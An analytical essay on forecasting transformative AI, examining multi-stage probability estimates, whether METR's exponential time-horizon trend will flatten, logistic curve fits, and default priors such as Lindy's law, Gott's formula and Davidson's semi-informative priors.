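| Run it for under $25 an hour | 16% | Costs must fall about 100,000-fold |
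| Build cheap, capable robots | 60% | Most jobs involve physical work |
| Make enough chips and electricity | 46% | The need could be anywhere from modest to impossible |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | Mass unemployment would alarm governments |
| Avoid delay caused by AI itself | 90% | An advanced AI might advise stopping |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | A 40% chance of severe war, and a 75% chance that it delays AI past the deadline |
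| Avoid derailment by pandemic | 90% | A 5% risk each from natural and engineered diseases |
| Avoid derailment by depression | 95% | A 10% chance of one, and an even chance that it matters |

The product is 0.4%.

The first three steps have had the most testing since 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote when GPT-4 was the leading model, and AI has since gone from completing tasks that take people minutes to completing ones that take hours. No AI yet does nearly all jobs, so the question of algorithms is still open, but their 60% estimate for that step looks low now. Their evidence from driving has also weakened. They doubted that AI drivers would match people on cost and quality even by 2043, but Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities.

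The second step has largely succeeded for software. AI models learned to program in a few years, helped by tasks that a computer can check and many copies can attempt at once. Nobody has shown that this works for cooking or nursing. The worry was that an AI chef can't learn from a hundred soufflés baked one after another any faster than a person can.

On cost, they estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations a second. At the top of that range, one AI worker would need about a million NVIDIA H100 chips. The models that now do hours of programming work run on a tiny fraction of that, so at least some skilled work needs far less computation than they estimated for the brain. They had allowed for this possibility, but gave at most a 20% chance to savings as large as they thought necessary.

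The supply of chips has also grown faster than they expected, though the test is less direct. They called 50% annual growth in NVIDIA's data-centre revenue "blistering", and that revenue grew more than sevenfold over its next two financial years. Part of the rise came from higher prices rather than more chips. It is not yet clear whether they were right about robots.

The political and economic steps have hardly been tested. No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI development in the past three and a half years, but if the 30% risk from war is spread evenly up to 2043, there was a 94% chance that war wouldn't have derailed it by now.

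Even if the first three steps were certain, which is more than the evidence supports, the probabilities of the remaining seven would multiply to only 10%, or 17% if robots aren't needed. So events since 2023 have made 0.4% look much too low, but they haven't shown that the true figure is high. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about chips, electricity and politics.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

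The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this way of reasoning. His main example, in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75%.

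The argument against multiplying stages goes roughly like this:

1. The probability of a later stage should assume that every earlier one has succeeded.
2. People don't revise their picture of the world enough when they merely imagine those successes, so their later probabilities are too low.
3. They are also reluctant to give any stage 95% or more, and they overlook ways of skipping a stage.
4. So with enough stages, almost any event can seem improbable, including events that go on to happen.

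A motivated sceptic can also keep adding stages. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method, which he calls "doomed".

The best-known reply is *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) by jefftk, a blogger whom Yudkowsky had criticised by name. It defends an earlier estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. The estimate used conditional probabilities, and its author could find no alternative route with a serious chance of success. jefftk admits that it is hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have succeeded, and treats this as a reason to give such estimates less weight. But businesses routinely use the same method to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, and it does better than guessing the total.

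The comparison with businesses supports the method only where there is data. A shop can count how many customers reach each stage, but no one has watched an AGI go through Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps. Still, listing steps corrects people's tendency to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes in a passage quoted by Farnam Street. If seven steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is only 48%, which is lower than most people would guess.

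*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake. A forecaster who lists many routes to transformative AI can make it look likely by slightly overestimating the chance of each. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one works. At 2% each, the chance is 18%.

So premise 4 doesn't show that multiplication is invalid. The rule itself is a theorem of probability:

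$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$

The result is only as reliable as the conditional probabilities used to calculate it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered this objection in a section titled "Is our framework a trick?" They said they had defined the steps broadly so as not to exclude alternative routes. They had also adjusted later probabilities for earlier successes, sometimes downwards. For example, they raised the risk of war because a country about to fall behind in AGI has more reason to start one. The same steps gave a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100, which shows that the method doesn't always produce a tiny probability.

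The defence is reasonable, but at least one of their numbers doesn't seem to follow the rule. More than nine-tenths of their 16% probability of cheap AGI comes from cases in which an AI worker needs at most $10^{17}$ operations a second. In those cases, by their figures, the AI workers needed for a tenth of the world's labour could run on at most about three million silicon wafers. Yet for the chip step they gave equal weight to seven levels of demand, three of which were 100 million wafers or more. Training might need that many, but if it doesn't, success on cost should have raised their probability for the chip step well above 46%.

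### When the steps stand or fall together

Suppose a forecast has ten steps, each with an 80% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

$0.8^{10} = 0.11$

Now suppose that half of the possible worlds are favourable to AI, and in those each step has a 98% chance, while in the other half each has a 62% chance. The average for any single step is still 80%. But the chance that all ten succeed is

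$0.5 \times 0.98^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.62^{10} = 0.41$

Nearly all of the 41% comes from the favourable worlds, because ten successes at 62% happen less than 1% of the time.

Multiplying the correct conditional probabilities also gives 41%. The first step has an 80% chance of success, but each success makes it more likely that the world is favourable. After four successes the next step has a 93% chance, and after nine it has a 97% chance. Using 80% for all ten steps would be the same mistake that Arbital attributes to Silver.

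AI forecasts probably contain some correlation of this sort. If algorithms improve quickly, AI becomes cheaper to run, investors put more money into chips, and robots become easier to control. Rapid progress may also make regulation and war more likely, though, since it gives governments and rivals more reason to act. If a critic lists ten things that might go wrong without giving probabilities, readers have to estimate the probabilities and correlations themselves. They may well give each problem a modest chance and multiply as if the problems were independent.

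A product of doubts is also an argument, so the mixture formula applies to it. Before the contest, the judges' own probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Suppose a reader in 2023 thought it 80% likely that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument was sound, and used the most sceptical judge's 10% as the fallback. The result would have been

$0.8 \times 0.004 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.023$

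or 2.3%, nearly six times their estimate. With the least sceptical judge's 45%, it would have been 9.3%.

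## The objection that every exponential flattens

Some critics say that AI progress must stop, not just that it may. They argue that nothing grows forever. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and AI progress depends on chips, electricity and money, none of which can keep doubling for long in a finite world. The line on METR's chart will bend eventually, so anyone who extends it far enough will be wrong. Even Astral Codex Ten concedes that this is technically true.

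Unlike a test score, which can't exceed 100%, the time horizon has no maximum. An AI that could do every task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. This doesn't help the forecaster much, because chips, electricity and money are still finite.

### Will growth end below the level that matters?

Step by step, the objection is:

1. No exponential growth continues forever.
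2. The time horizon of AI models has been growing exponentially.
3. So that growth will end.
4. So the time horizon won't reach the level on which the forecast depends.

Step 3 follows from the first two if one ignores the quibble. Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because growth could end above the level in question. The critic has to add that the ceiling is below that level, which is the claim a forecaster will dispute.

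The simplest S-curve, the logistic curve, shows how much the ceiling matters:

$h(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$

Here $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ is the early growth rate, and $t_0$ is the inflection point, when the curve has reached half its ceiling and is adding the most hours per month. Long before $t_0$ the curve is almost identical to the exponential $K e^{r(t - t_0)}$. Dividing the logistic by this exponential gives

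$\frac{h(t)}{K e^{r(t - t_0)}} = 1 - \frac{h(t)}{K}$

The logistic curve is lower than its matching exponential by a fraction equal to the logistic's current value divided by its ceiling. It is 1% lower at one hundredth of the ceiling, 10% lower at one tenth, and 50% lower at the inflection point, which is half the ceiling.

In the invented forecast, an Automated Coder needs an 80% time horizon of 2,000 hours. The table shows how long a logistic ceiling would delay reaching that horizon if it initially doubles every four months.

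| Ceiling on the 80% horizon | Delay in reaching 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 2,000 hours or less | Never reached |
| 2,200 hours | 14 months |
| 4,000 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 hours | Just over 1 month |

So a logistic ceiling either keeps the forecast from coming true or delays it by a few months, unless the ceiling is barely above the threshold. (Other S-curves slow down earlier and would delay it longer.) A critic who says only that every exponential flattens has given no reason to raise the forecaster's 10% chance that growth stops before the threshold.

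### Why early data hide the ceiling

The ceiling is hard to read off the chart because a logistic curve stays close to an exponential for a long time, and the measurements are rough. In January 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The bottom of that interval is 47% below the estimate. At the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, a model would be 50% below the exponential, so even there a single result could look like ordinary noise.

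A series of models gives more information because errors that differ between models partly cancel, but it still doesn't give much. METR's 131-day doubling time since 2023 had an interval from 107 to 161 days. On a logistic curve the growth rate is $r(1 - h/K)$, so at one tenth of the ceiling the doubling time would have lengthened from 131 days to only 146, which is within that interval. Some errors also don't cancel, because a mistake in the estimated human times for long tasks would push the horizons of all the recent models the same way.

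The warning also comes late. With a four-month doubling time, the logistic curve falls 20% below the exponential only eight months before its inflection point.

Simulated data show the same problem. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier generated points from a known S-curve, added noise, and repeatedly fitted an S-curve as more points came in. Three points would have been enough without noise, but with noise the fit was very bad during the exponential phase and still wrong in the middle stretch, after more than 40 points. It matched the true curve only once the data began to level off. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) similarly conclude that S-curves often fit past data very well but tend to predict the future poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it.

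Better measurements wouldn't necessarily solve this. An earlier blog version of that paper, *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, starts from the equation behind the logistic curve:

$\frac{dh}{dt} = r\,h\left(1 - \frac{h}{K}\right)$

The term $h/K$ is the dampening, which slows growth as $h$ approaches the ceiling. In a real process, nobody knows whether the dampening has this form. It could be any function that is near zero when $h$ is small and reaches one at the ceiling, including one that stays at exactly zero until late and then rises steeply. In that case, even perfect early data would give no information about the ceiling. The post gives the example of a new product whose first buyers are enthusiasts, where sales to them are weak evidence of how many ordinary customers will follow.

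A shortage of training text might not slow AI progress at all until developers had used nearly all the text available, so a straight line on METR's chart is weak evidence that no shortage is coming.

### The claim that AI had already passed its inflection point

On its page about the chart, METR says it rejects logistic fits mainly because it has seen no slowing. It adds that when only the left side of the curve is available, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. The second reason is a good one not to trust a fitted ceiling, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is far away.

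In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025 (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*). Each model was state of the art when released. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months earlier.

That date implies a low ceiling. METR's figures at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. If those models were near the halfway point, the ceiling was only about three and a half hours.

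Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for the flattening. They split a model's ability into two parts, the base model and reasoning, meaning the training that gets a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI's o1 introduced this kind of training in 2024. Their formula for the horizon of a model released on date $d$ is

$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$

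where $b$ is base ability, $r$ is reasoning ability (zero for models without it), and the two constants set how much each contributes. With an S-curve for each part, the base model's inflection point came out as 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning as 6 June 2026, still four months in the future. On this account base models were levelling off because scaling them had become too expensive, and reasoning arrived in time to keep the total growing.

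Because the parts are multiplied together, each one adds its own growth rate to the total while it is in its exponential phase. As each part levels off, the total grows more slowly, and it stops growing when the last part does. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. With ten parts instead of two, growth could go on for a very long time. The model has an approaching plateau because it assumes only two parts, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau is built in unless another breakthrough arrives. They leave it to others to judge whether to expect one.

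They compared five curves by mean squared error, the average squared distance between each curve and METR's horizons. Lower is better.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model with splines (flexible joined curves) | 512 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 |

The single S-curve has a typical error of about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair. They chose the single S-curve to minimise the error shown in the table, whereas METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 10% miss the same weight for any model. In the table, a 10% miss on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes, counts about a thousand times as much as a 10% miss on GPT-4, whose horizon is about 5 minutes. The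 S-curves also have more adjustable parameters, and each curve is scored on the same 15 models used to fit it.

The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. The two-part model with exponentials can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly if the contribution of reasoning is set close to zero, so its best fit should be no worse. Its error is eight times larger because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success rates on individual tasks instead of to the horizons. The fairest comparison is among the three two-part models, because they fitted all three the same way. Among these, S-curves beat exponentials by a wide margin, though a big overshoot on the last few AI models could account for most of that margin.

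Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They also say that continued exponential growth is plausible. Their evidence is good enough to show this fragility, but it doesn't justify the title of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, which is *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

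### What later models scored

METR's later results went well past three and a half hours.

| Model | METR's 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | About 16 hours | Unreliable above 16 hours |
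| GPT-6 Astra (autumn 2026) | About a working week | – |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which she wrote after joining METR. The last row comes from METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, which I cite as Faisal (2026) reports it in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

These figures aren't quite comparable with those Ge and colleagues used, because METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. Raising the fitted ceiling by the same proportion gives a little over five hours. Opus 4.5 was right at that level, as was the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, so neither result was conclusive alone. No reasonable adjustment of the single S-curve allows for a horizon of a working week, which is about 40 hours.

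The two-part model lasted longer. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, when a seven-month doubling time would have taken the horizon to around six hours. By then both parts were at or past their inflection points, so neither could more than double again. The horizon could therefore grow at most fourfold, to 24 hours, or to 37 hours after adding 55% for the new tasks. This limit is very generous, since base ability was already a year and a half past its inflection point, but GPT-6 Astra still exceeded it slightly. So the two-part model with these dates is probably wrong too, though the evidence against it is weaker.

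Growth may even have sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, based partly on benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Percentage growth on a logistic curve always slows, so a real acceleration would count against any single logistic curve, whatever its ceiling. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

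None of this refutes the general point that an exponential fit is fragile. Ge and colleagues could also say that a new breakthrough arrived, perhaps the use of AI to do AI research, and add a third S-curve, and they might be right. But if any unexpected growth counts as a breakthrough, no result can contradict the model, so its defenders would have to define a breakthrough in advance.

Future results could mislead in the other direction, because scores level off once models solve nearly every task in a test, even if their ability keeps growing. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, which left METR with little evidence of where the model's ability ended. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. A critic who points to a flat stretch on the chart should check that the test still has tasks the models fail.

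### Four curves through the same data

If the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, several shapes should fit METR's data about equally well. An early 2026 post, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested this with a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. The post treated METR's tasks as the questions and AI models as the students. It let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. If ability grows linearly, the time horizon grows exponentially.

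All four had similar scores for how well they would predict results left out of the fit, but their average dates for reaching two 50% horizons were very different. The post treats the longer horizon, 125 years, as a possible threshold for an Automated Coder.

| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
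| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating (an S-curve) | Almost never | Almost never |

Each date has a wide uncertainty range. For the 125-year mark, it runs from June 2031 to October 2033 on the straight line, and from July 2028 to March 2032 on the quadratic. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the post treats METR's human times as exact.

When several hypotheses predict the data equally well, the data don't change their relative probabilities. Someone whose credence in the saturating curve was 10% or 60% before seeing the data should have about the same credence afterward. The post also includes a curve in which ability becomes infinite on a definite date, and the data didn't shift the estimate of that date.

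So a good fit to past data can't prove the forecaster's claim that growth will continue exponentially or the critic's claim that it won't. The power law could have shown recent growth to be slower or faster than exponential, and it showed faster growth, which is some evidence that growth hadn't begun to slow. GPT-6 Astra's working week is still short of one month, so the forecasts that separate these curves can't be tested yet.

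Another of the post's claims, that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, drew more argument. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model of his own gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. This dispute is about how long the horizons are now, not whether their growth is about to slow. On the straight-line trend, the post's stricter definition of 80% success delays the one-month mark from February 2029 to October 2030.

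The unit of measurement can also make progress appear to slow. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model family improving at a steady rate would appear to improve quickly until its horizon reached about 30 minutes, and then slow down. Someone could take that slowdown for an inflection point even if the pace of AI research had not changed.

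### Predictions of flattening that came too early

Forecasters have often seen that a trend must end but misjudged when. Astral Codex Ten gives Ge and colleagues as one example and the United Nations' birth rate projections as another. For countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations has repeatedly projected that the decline was about to slow, but the rates have kept falling at much the same pace. The decline must stop eventually, because a birth rate can't fall below zero. It may have stopped in South Korea in 2025, but it was continuing in Colombia and Chile.

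The other example is solar power. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that new installations would level off or even shrink, but they kept growing. A reader who noticed that the first few projections were all too low would have had good reason to adjust the next one upwards.

These cases show that a trend that must eventually flatten need not flatten soon. They don't show how often predictions of imminent flattening fail, because Astral Codex Ten picked them for a list of notable mistakes, which would have left out correct predictions. To judge how far to trust a forecast of flattening, one would need a collection of trends chosen without regard to how they turned out.

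Astral Codex Ten also describes a trend that stopped. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets. Each generation improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and the record still stands because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

The aircraft record partly supports both sides. Someone who saw propellers approaching their limit would have been wrong to conclude that aircraft were too. A critic could likewise be right that base models are levelling off but wrong that AI is. But someone who expected new types of engine to keep appearing because they always had would also have been wrong. Each generation had an engineering limit, and whether another followed depended on money.

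### Finding the ceiling by other means

It is sometimes possible to estimate a ceiling without waiting for the curve to bend. A disease can't infect more people than there are. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* also mentions the herd immunity threshold, the share of the population that has to be immune before an epidemic starts to shrink. If each case would infect $R_0$ others in a population with no immunity, and people mix at random, that share is

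$1 - \frac{1}{R_0}$

With an $R_0$ of 3, an epidemic starts to shrink once two thirds of people are immune. An epidemiologist can work this out in the first weeks, when the case numbers still look purely exponential. Similarly, an engineer could have calculated a ramjet's maximum airspeed roughly.

Nobody has a formula like that for AI ability, but people can examine what progress depends on. METR examined this at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and, as Infobae reports, saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This finding is more relevant to the next year than any curve fit. But METR was not confident in it, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. Outsiders also can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,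 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Critics can use the same approach. The post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for success) took up a sizeable share of the computing budget. Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than the whole budget while it was a small part of the total, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budget.

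This is a supported objection, with a mechanism and a date, so a forecaster can calculate how much it would change the forecast. Suppose the horizon in the invented forecast doubles every four months through 2026 and every seven months after that. The 80% horizon then reaches 2,000 hours in mid-2030 instead of early 2029, a delay of a year and a half, even though the critic hasn't claimed that progress will ever stop.

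The slowdown hadn't shown up by November 2026, when Faisal reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, the rate in the post's title. But a doubling time averaged over several years of models would barely change if growth had slowed only in the last few months, and the prediction still has a year left.

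## What to expect when a trend is not understood

Nobody fully understands why AI models keep improving as developers train them with more data and computing power, so nobody can calculate when the improvement will end. A forecaster still has to give a probability that it ends before 2029. The default expectation is what a forecaster should assume about a trend when nobody understands it well enough to calculate its end.

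When a trend is not understood, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten defaults to Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old in 2026. He therefore expects it to last about seven more years and gives a 22% chance that it will end within two.

He illustrates the rule with two geysers and a visitor who knows nothing about geysers. One last erupted ten minutes ago, and the other 100,000 years ago. The visitor should think the first far more likely to erupt within the hour. If something has lasted for a time $t$, the chance that it ends within a further time $x$ is

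$\frac{x}{t + x}$

This gives 60/70, or 86%, for the first geyser and about one in 900 million for the second. For AI it gives 2/(7 + 2), which is Alexander's 22%.

### Gott at the Berlin Wall

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the formula in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), before it was applied to AI. In *A grim reckoning* (1997), he recalls visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He had no special knowledge of East–West relations, but he assumed that he had come at a random moment in the Wall's life. That gave a 50% chance that he was seeing the middle half of its life, in which case it would last for another one-third to three times its current age. He told a friend that there was a 50% chance it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

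The same reasoning gives the chance that a trend ends soon:

1. We are observing the trend at a random moment in its life.
2. So the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from zero to one.
3. A trend of age $t$ ends within $x$ years only if that fraction is more than $t/(t + x)$.
4. The chance of this is $1 - t/(t + x)$, which equals $x/(t + x)$.

A trend that has lasted seven years will end within the next two only if it is already more than seven ninths of the way through, and the chance of that is two ninths.

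The chance of lasting at least $x$ more years is then $t/(t + x)$, which is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. It equals one half when $x = t$, so the median remaining life is the trend's present age. The mean is infinite because the chance falls slowly as $x$ grows. A seven-year-old trend has a 10% chance of lasting another 63 years and a 1% chance of lasting another 693.

Alexander's "on average" is therefore imprecise, and the forecast depends on whether it means the median or the mean. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, points out that a rule can set either the median or the mean remaining life equal to the present age $t$, but not both. Using the mean requires an exponent of 2, so the chance of lasting $x$ more years becomes $(t/(t+x))^2$. The chance that AI's trend ends within two years would then be 40% instead of 22%. Alexander's geyser example uses the median, so 22% fits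 his argument.

### Is this a random moment?

Gott wouldn't use the formula at a wedding, because the guests haven't come at a random moment in the marriage but to see it begin. People don't look at METR's chart at random moments either. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argued similarly that more people become interested in AGI timelines as AGI gets closer, so most of them will live near the end of the wait. Suppose the audience for METR's chart doubles every year until the trend ends, and then loses interest. Half of the viewing happens in the last year, so a typical viewer should expect one more year of growth, however old the trend is.

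Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, makes a more basic objection. Gott knew the Wall's age, so he knew he was visiting in its eighth year, not at a random moment. Learning that something has lasted eight years rules out every shorter lifespan, but it doesn't change how likely the longer ones are relative to each other. Those probabilities have to come from somewhere else.

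Caves shows that Gott's formula is right only for scale-free phenomena, where the observer has no idea whether such things typically last days or centuries. People usually do have some idea. For example, a stranger who used the formula at a woman's fiftieth birthday party would give her a one in three chance of living past 150.

Ord offers a way to reach the formula without assuming a random moment. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending at any time, but nobody knows the rate, and every rate from zero to some maximum $K$ is equally likely. Averaged over those rates, the chance of lasting until age $t$ is

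$S(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-Kt}}{Kt}$

When $Kt$ is large, this is very close to $1/(Kt)$. Dividing the value at $t + x$ by the value at $t$ gives $t/(t + x)$, which is Gott's result. The longer an observer sees the trend survive, the more reason they have to think its failure rate was low all along, even though that rate doesn't fall as the trend ages.

Ord finds that some version of Lindy's law holds even if the risk of ending rises with age, as long as it doesn't rise too fast. The law fails if the risk rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life. The risk may well be rising that way in AI, because developers' use of chips, electricity and money has been growing exponentially. If the risk of running short grows in proportion to use, it grows exponentially too, and Lindy's law would make the trend look safer than it is.

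### Gott's record

Gott's rule did well in his own tests. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) uses a version that gives a 95% chance that something's remaining lifetime will be between 1/39 and 39 times its age so far. Of the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his 1993 paper appeared, 40 had closed by 2007, all within the predicted range. Of the 312 world leaders whose outcomes he could determine, 295 (94.6%) left office within the range.

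The limits are so wide that this is weak support. For the musical *Cats*, they ran from 100 days to 415 years. Caves wanted to test the formula's 50% predictions instead, using a list of 24 dogs owned by his colleagues. Gott's formula gives every dog an even chance of reaching twice its present age. Caves picked the six dogs that were over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live that long, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By the formula, Gott would have had only an 11% chance of losing money overall. Gott replied that the formula applied to all 24 dogs, and that the six were special because Caves had picked the oldest.

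Lindy's law predicts that a trend will continue for as long as it has already lasted. Ord shows that if you applied the same rule to people, guessing once in every year of each person's life that their remaining years will equal their age, half of the guesses would be too high and half too low. But the guesses would be much too low for children and much too high for old people. A forecaster has only one trend to predict, so any evidence that it is young or old for its kind is a reason to depart from Lindy's law.

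### When the trend began

Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary starting point. The table shows what other start dates would imply, counting from 2026. Its last column recalculates the invented forecast of a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by early 2029, using the formula instead of the flat 10% chance that growth stops first.

| Start | What began then | Chance of ending within two years | Automated Coder by early 2029 |
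|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | METR's fastest doubling times | 50% | 33% |
| 2019 | Alexander's "scaling era" | 22% | 56% |
| 2012 | The deep learning boom | 12.5% | 65% |
| 1956 | AI as a research field | 3% | 75% |

A critic can choose 2024 and a forecaster 1956, and each can say that they are only applying the default.

The dates belong to different trends, though, and one can end while another continues. If the doubling time of three to four months that began in 2024 ended, the time horizon might go back to doubling every seven months, or it might start doubling every two. Alexander says the rule predicts when a mysterious trend "changes shape", and speeding up is a change of shape. If half of all changes are accelerations, the chance of a slowdown within two years is 11%, not 22%. The last column of the table treats every change as a complete stop, so it understates the chance of an Automated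 Coder for any given start date.

### Fifty-fifty

A simpler default is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of indifference. Alexander applies it to the question "Are bloxors greeblic?" He says that because the words are meaningless, the probability should be 50%, and anyone who gives a different figure needs a reason.

The probability depends on how one divides the possibilities. "Will AI progress stop in the next two years?" has two possible answers, which suggests 50%. But someone who gives a 50% chance of a stop in the first year, and another 50% in the second if progress survives the first, arrives at 75%. Someone who lists four equally likely possibilities (progress stops, slows, continues or speeds up) arrives at 25%. The same problem affects the question of whether bloxors are greeblic, since 50% is probably much too high if "greeblic"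 is the name of a colour.

Lindy's law is also a form of indifference. Gott spreads the probability evenly over the fraction of a trend's life that has passed, while Ord spreads it evenly over the rate at which the trend might fail. Both work better than an even split between yes and no, because they give consistent answers for one year and for two. But knowing nothing about a trend is no reason to choose one over the other.

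### Base rates and reference classes

A forecaster who knows of a group of similar cases (a reference class) can use a base rate, which is how often something happened in those cases. Gott agrees that such data can give better forecasts than his formula, and gives the example of Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days on 27 May 1993.

| Information used | 95% range for Clinton's remaining days in office |
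|---|---|
| His 127 days so far | 3 to 4,953 |
| How long earlier presidents served | 72 to 4,295 |
| Election dates, the two-term limit, and past rates of death, resignation and re-election | 226 to 2,796 |

He left after 2,795 days, just inside the narrowest range. The history of earlier presidents helped a little, and the rules of the office helped much more.

People dispute which reference class to use for AI, though nobody disputes who has been president. A critic might choose earlier AI booms, which ended in "winters" within a decade or so. A forecaster might choose trends in computing, such as the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which lasted for half a century. AI in 2026 belongs to both classes. If 30% of the trends in the critic's class ended within any given three years, and 5% of those in the forecaster's, the choice of class would affect the estimate more than counting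 the cases more carefully would.

### Semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, is the most careful attempt at a default forecast for AGI. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year they hear how much effort and computing power has gone into the field, and that nobody has built AGI yet. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

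Davidson starts with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for questions such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI, and initially assumes that every value of that chance from zero to one is equally likely. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance within the next 16 years.

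The rule would have given AGI an absurdly high chance of arriving early, 50% in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability. To choose it, he considers what value would be reasonable for several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and inventions that transform work and society. He settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

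If the first-trial probability is $1/X$ and the first $n$ years have failed, the simplest version of his model gives the next $m$ years a chance of success of

$\frac{m}{n + m + X - 1}$

This is Gott's formula with $X - 1$ years added to the age. With $X = 300$, $n = 64$ and $m = 16$, it gives 4%. The probability is higher if the trials are increases in computing power instead of calendar years, because computing power was growing fast. Davidson weighted several versions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8% by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

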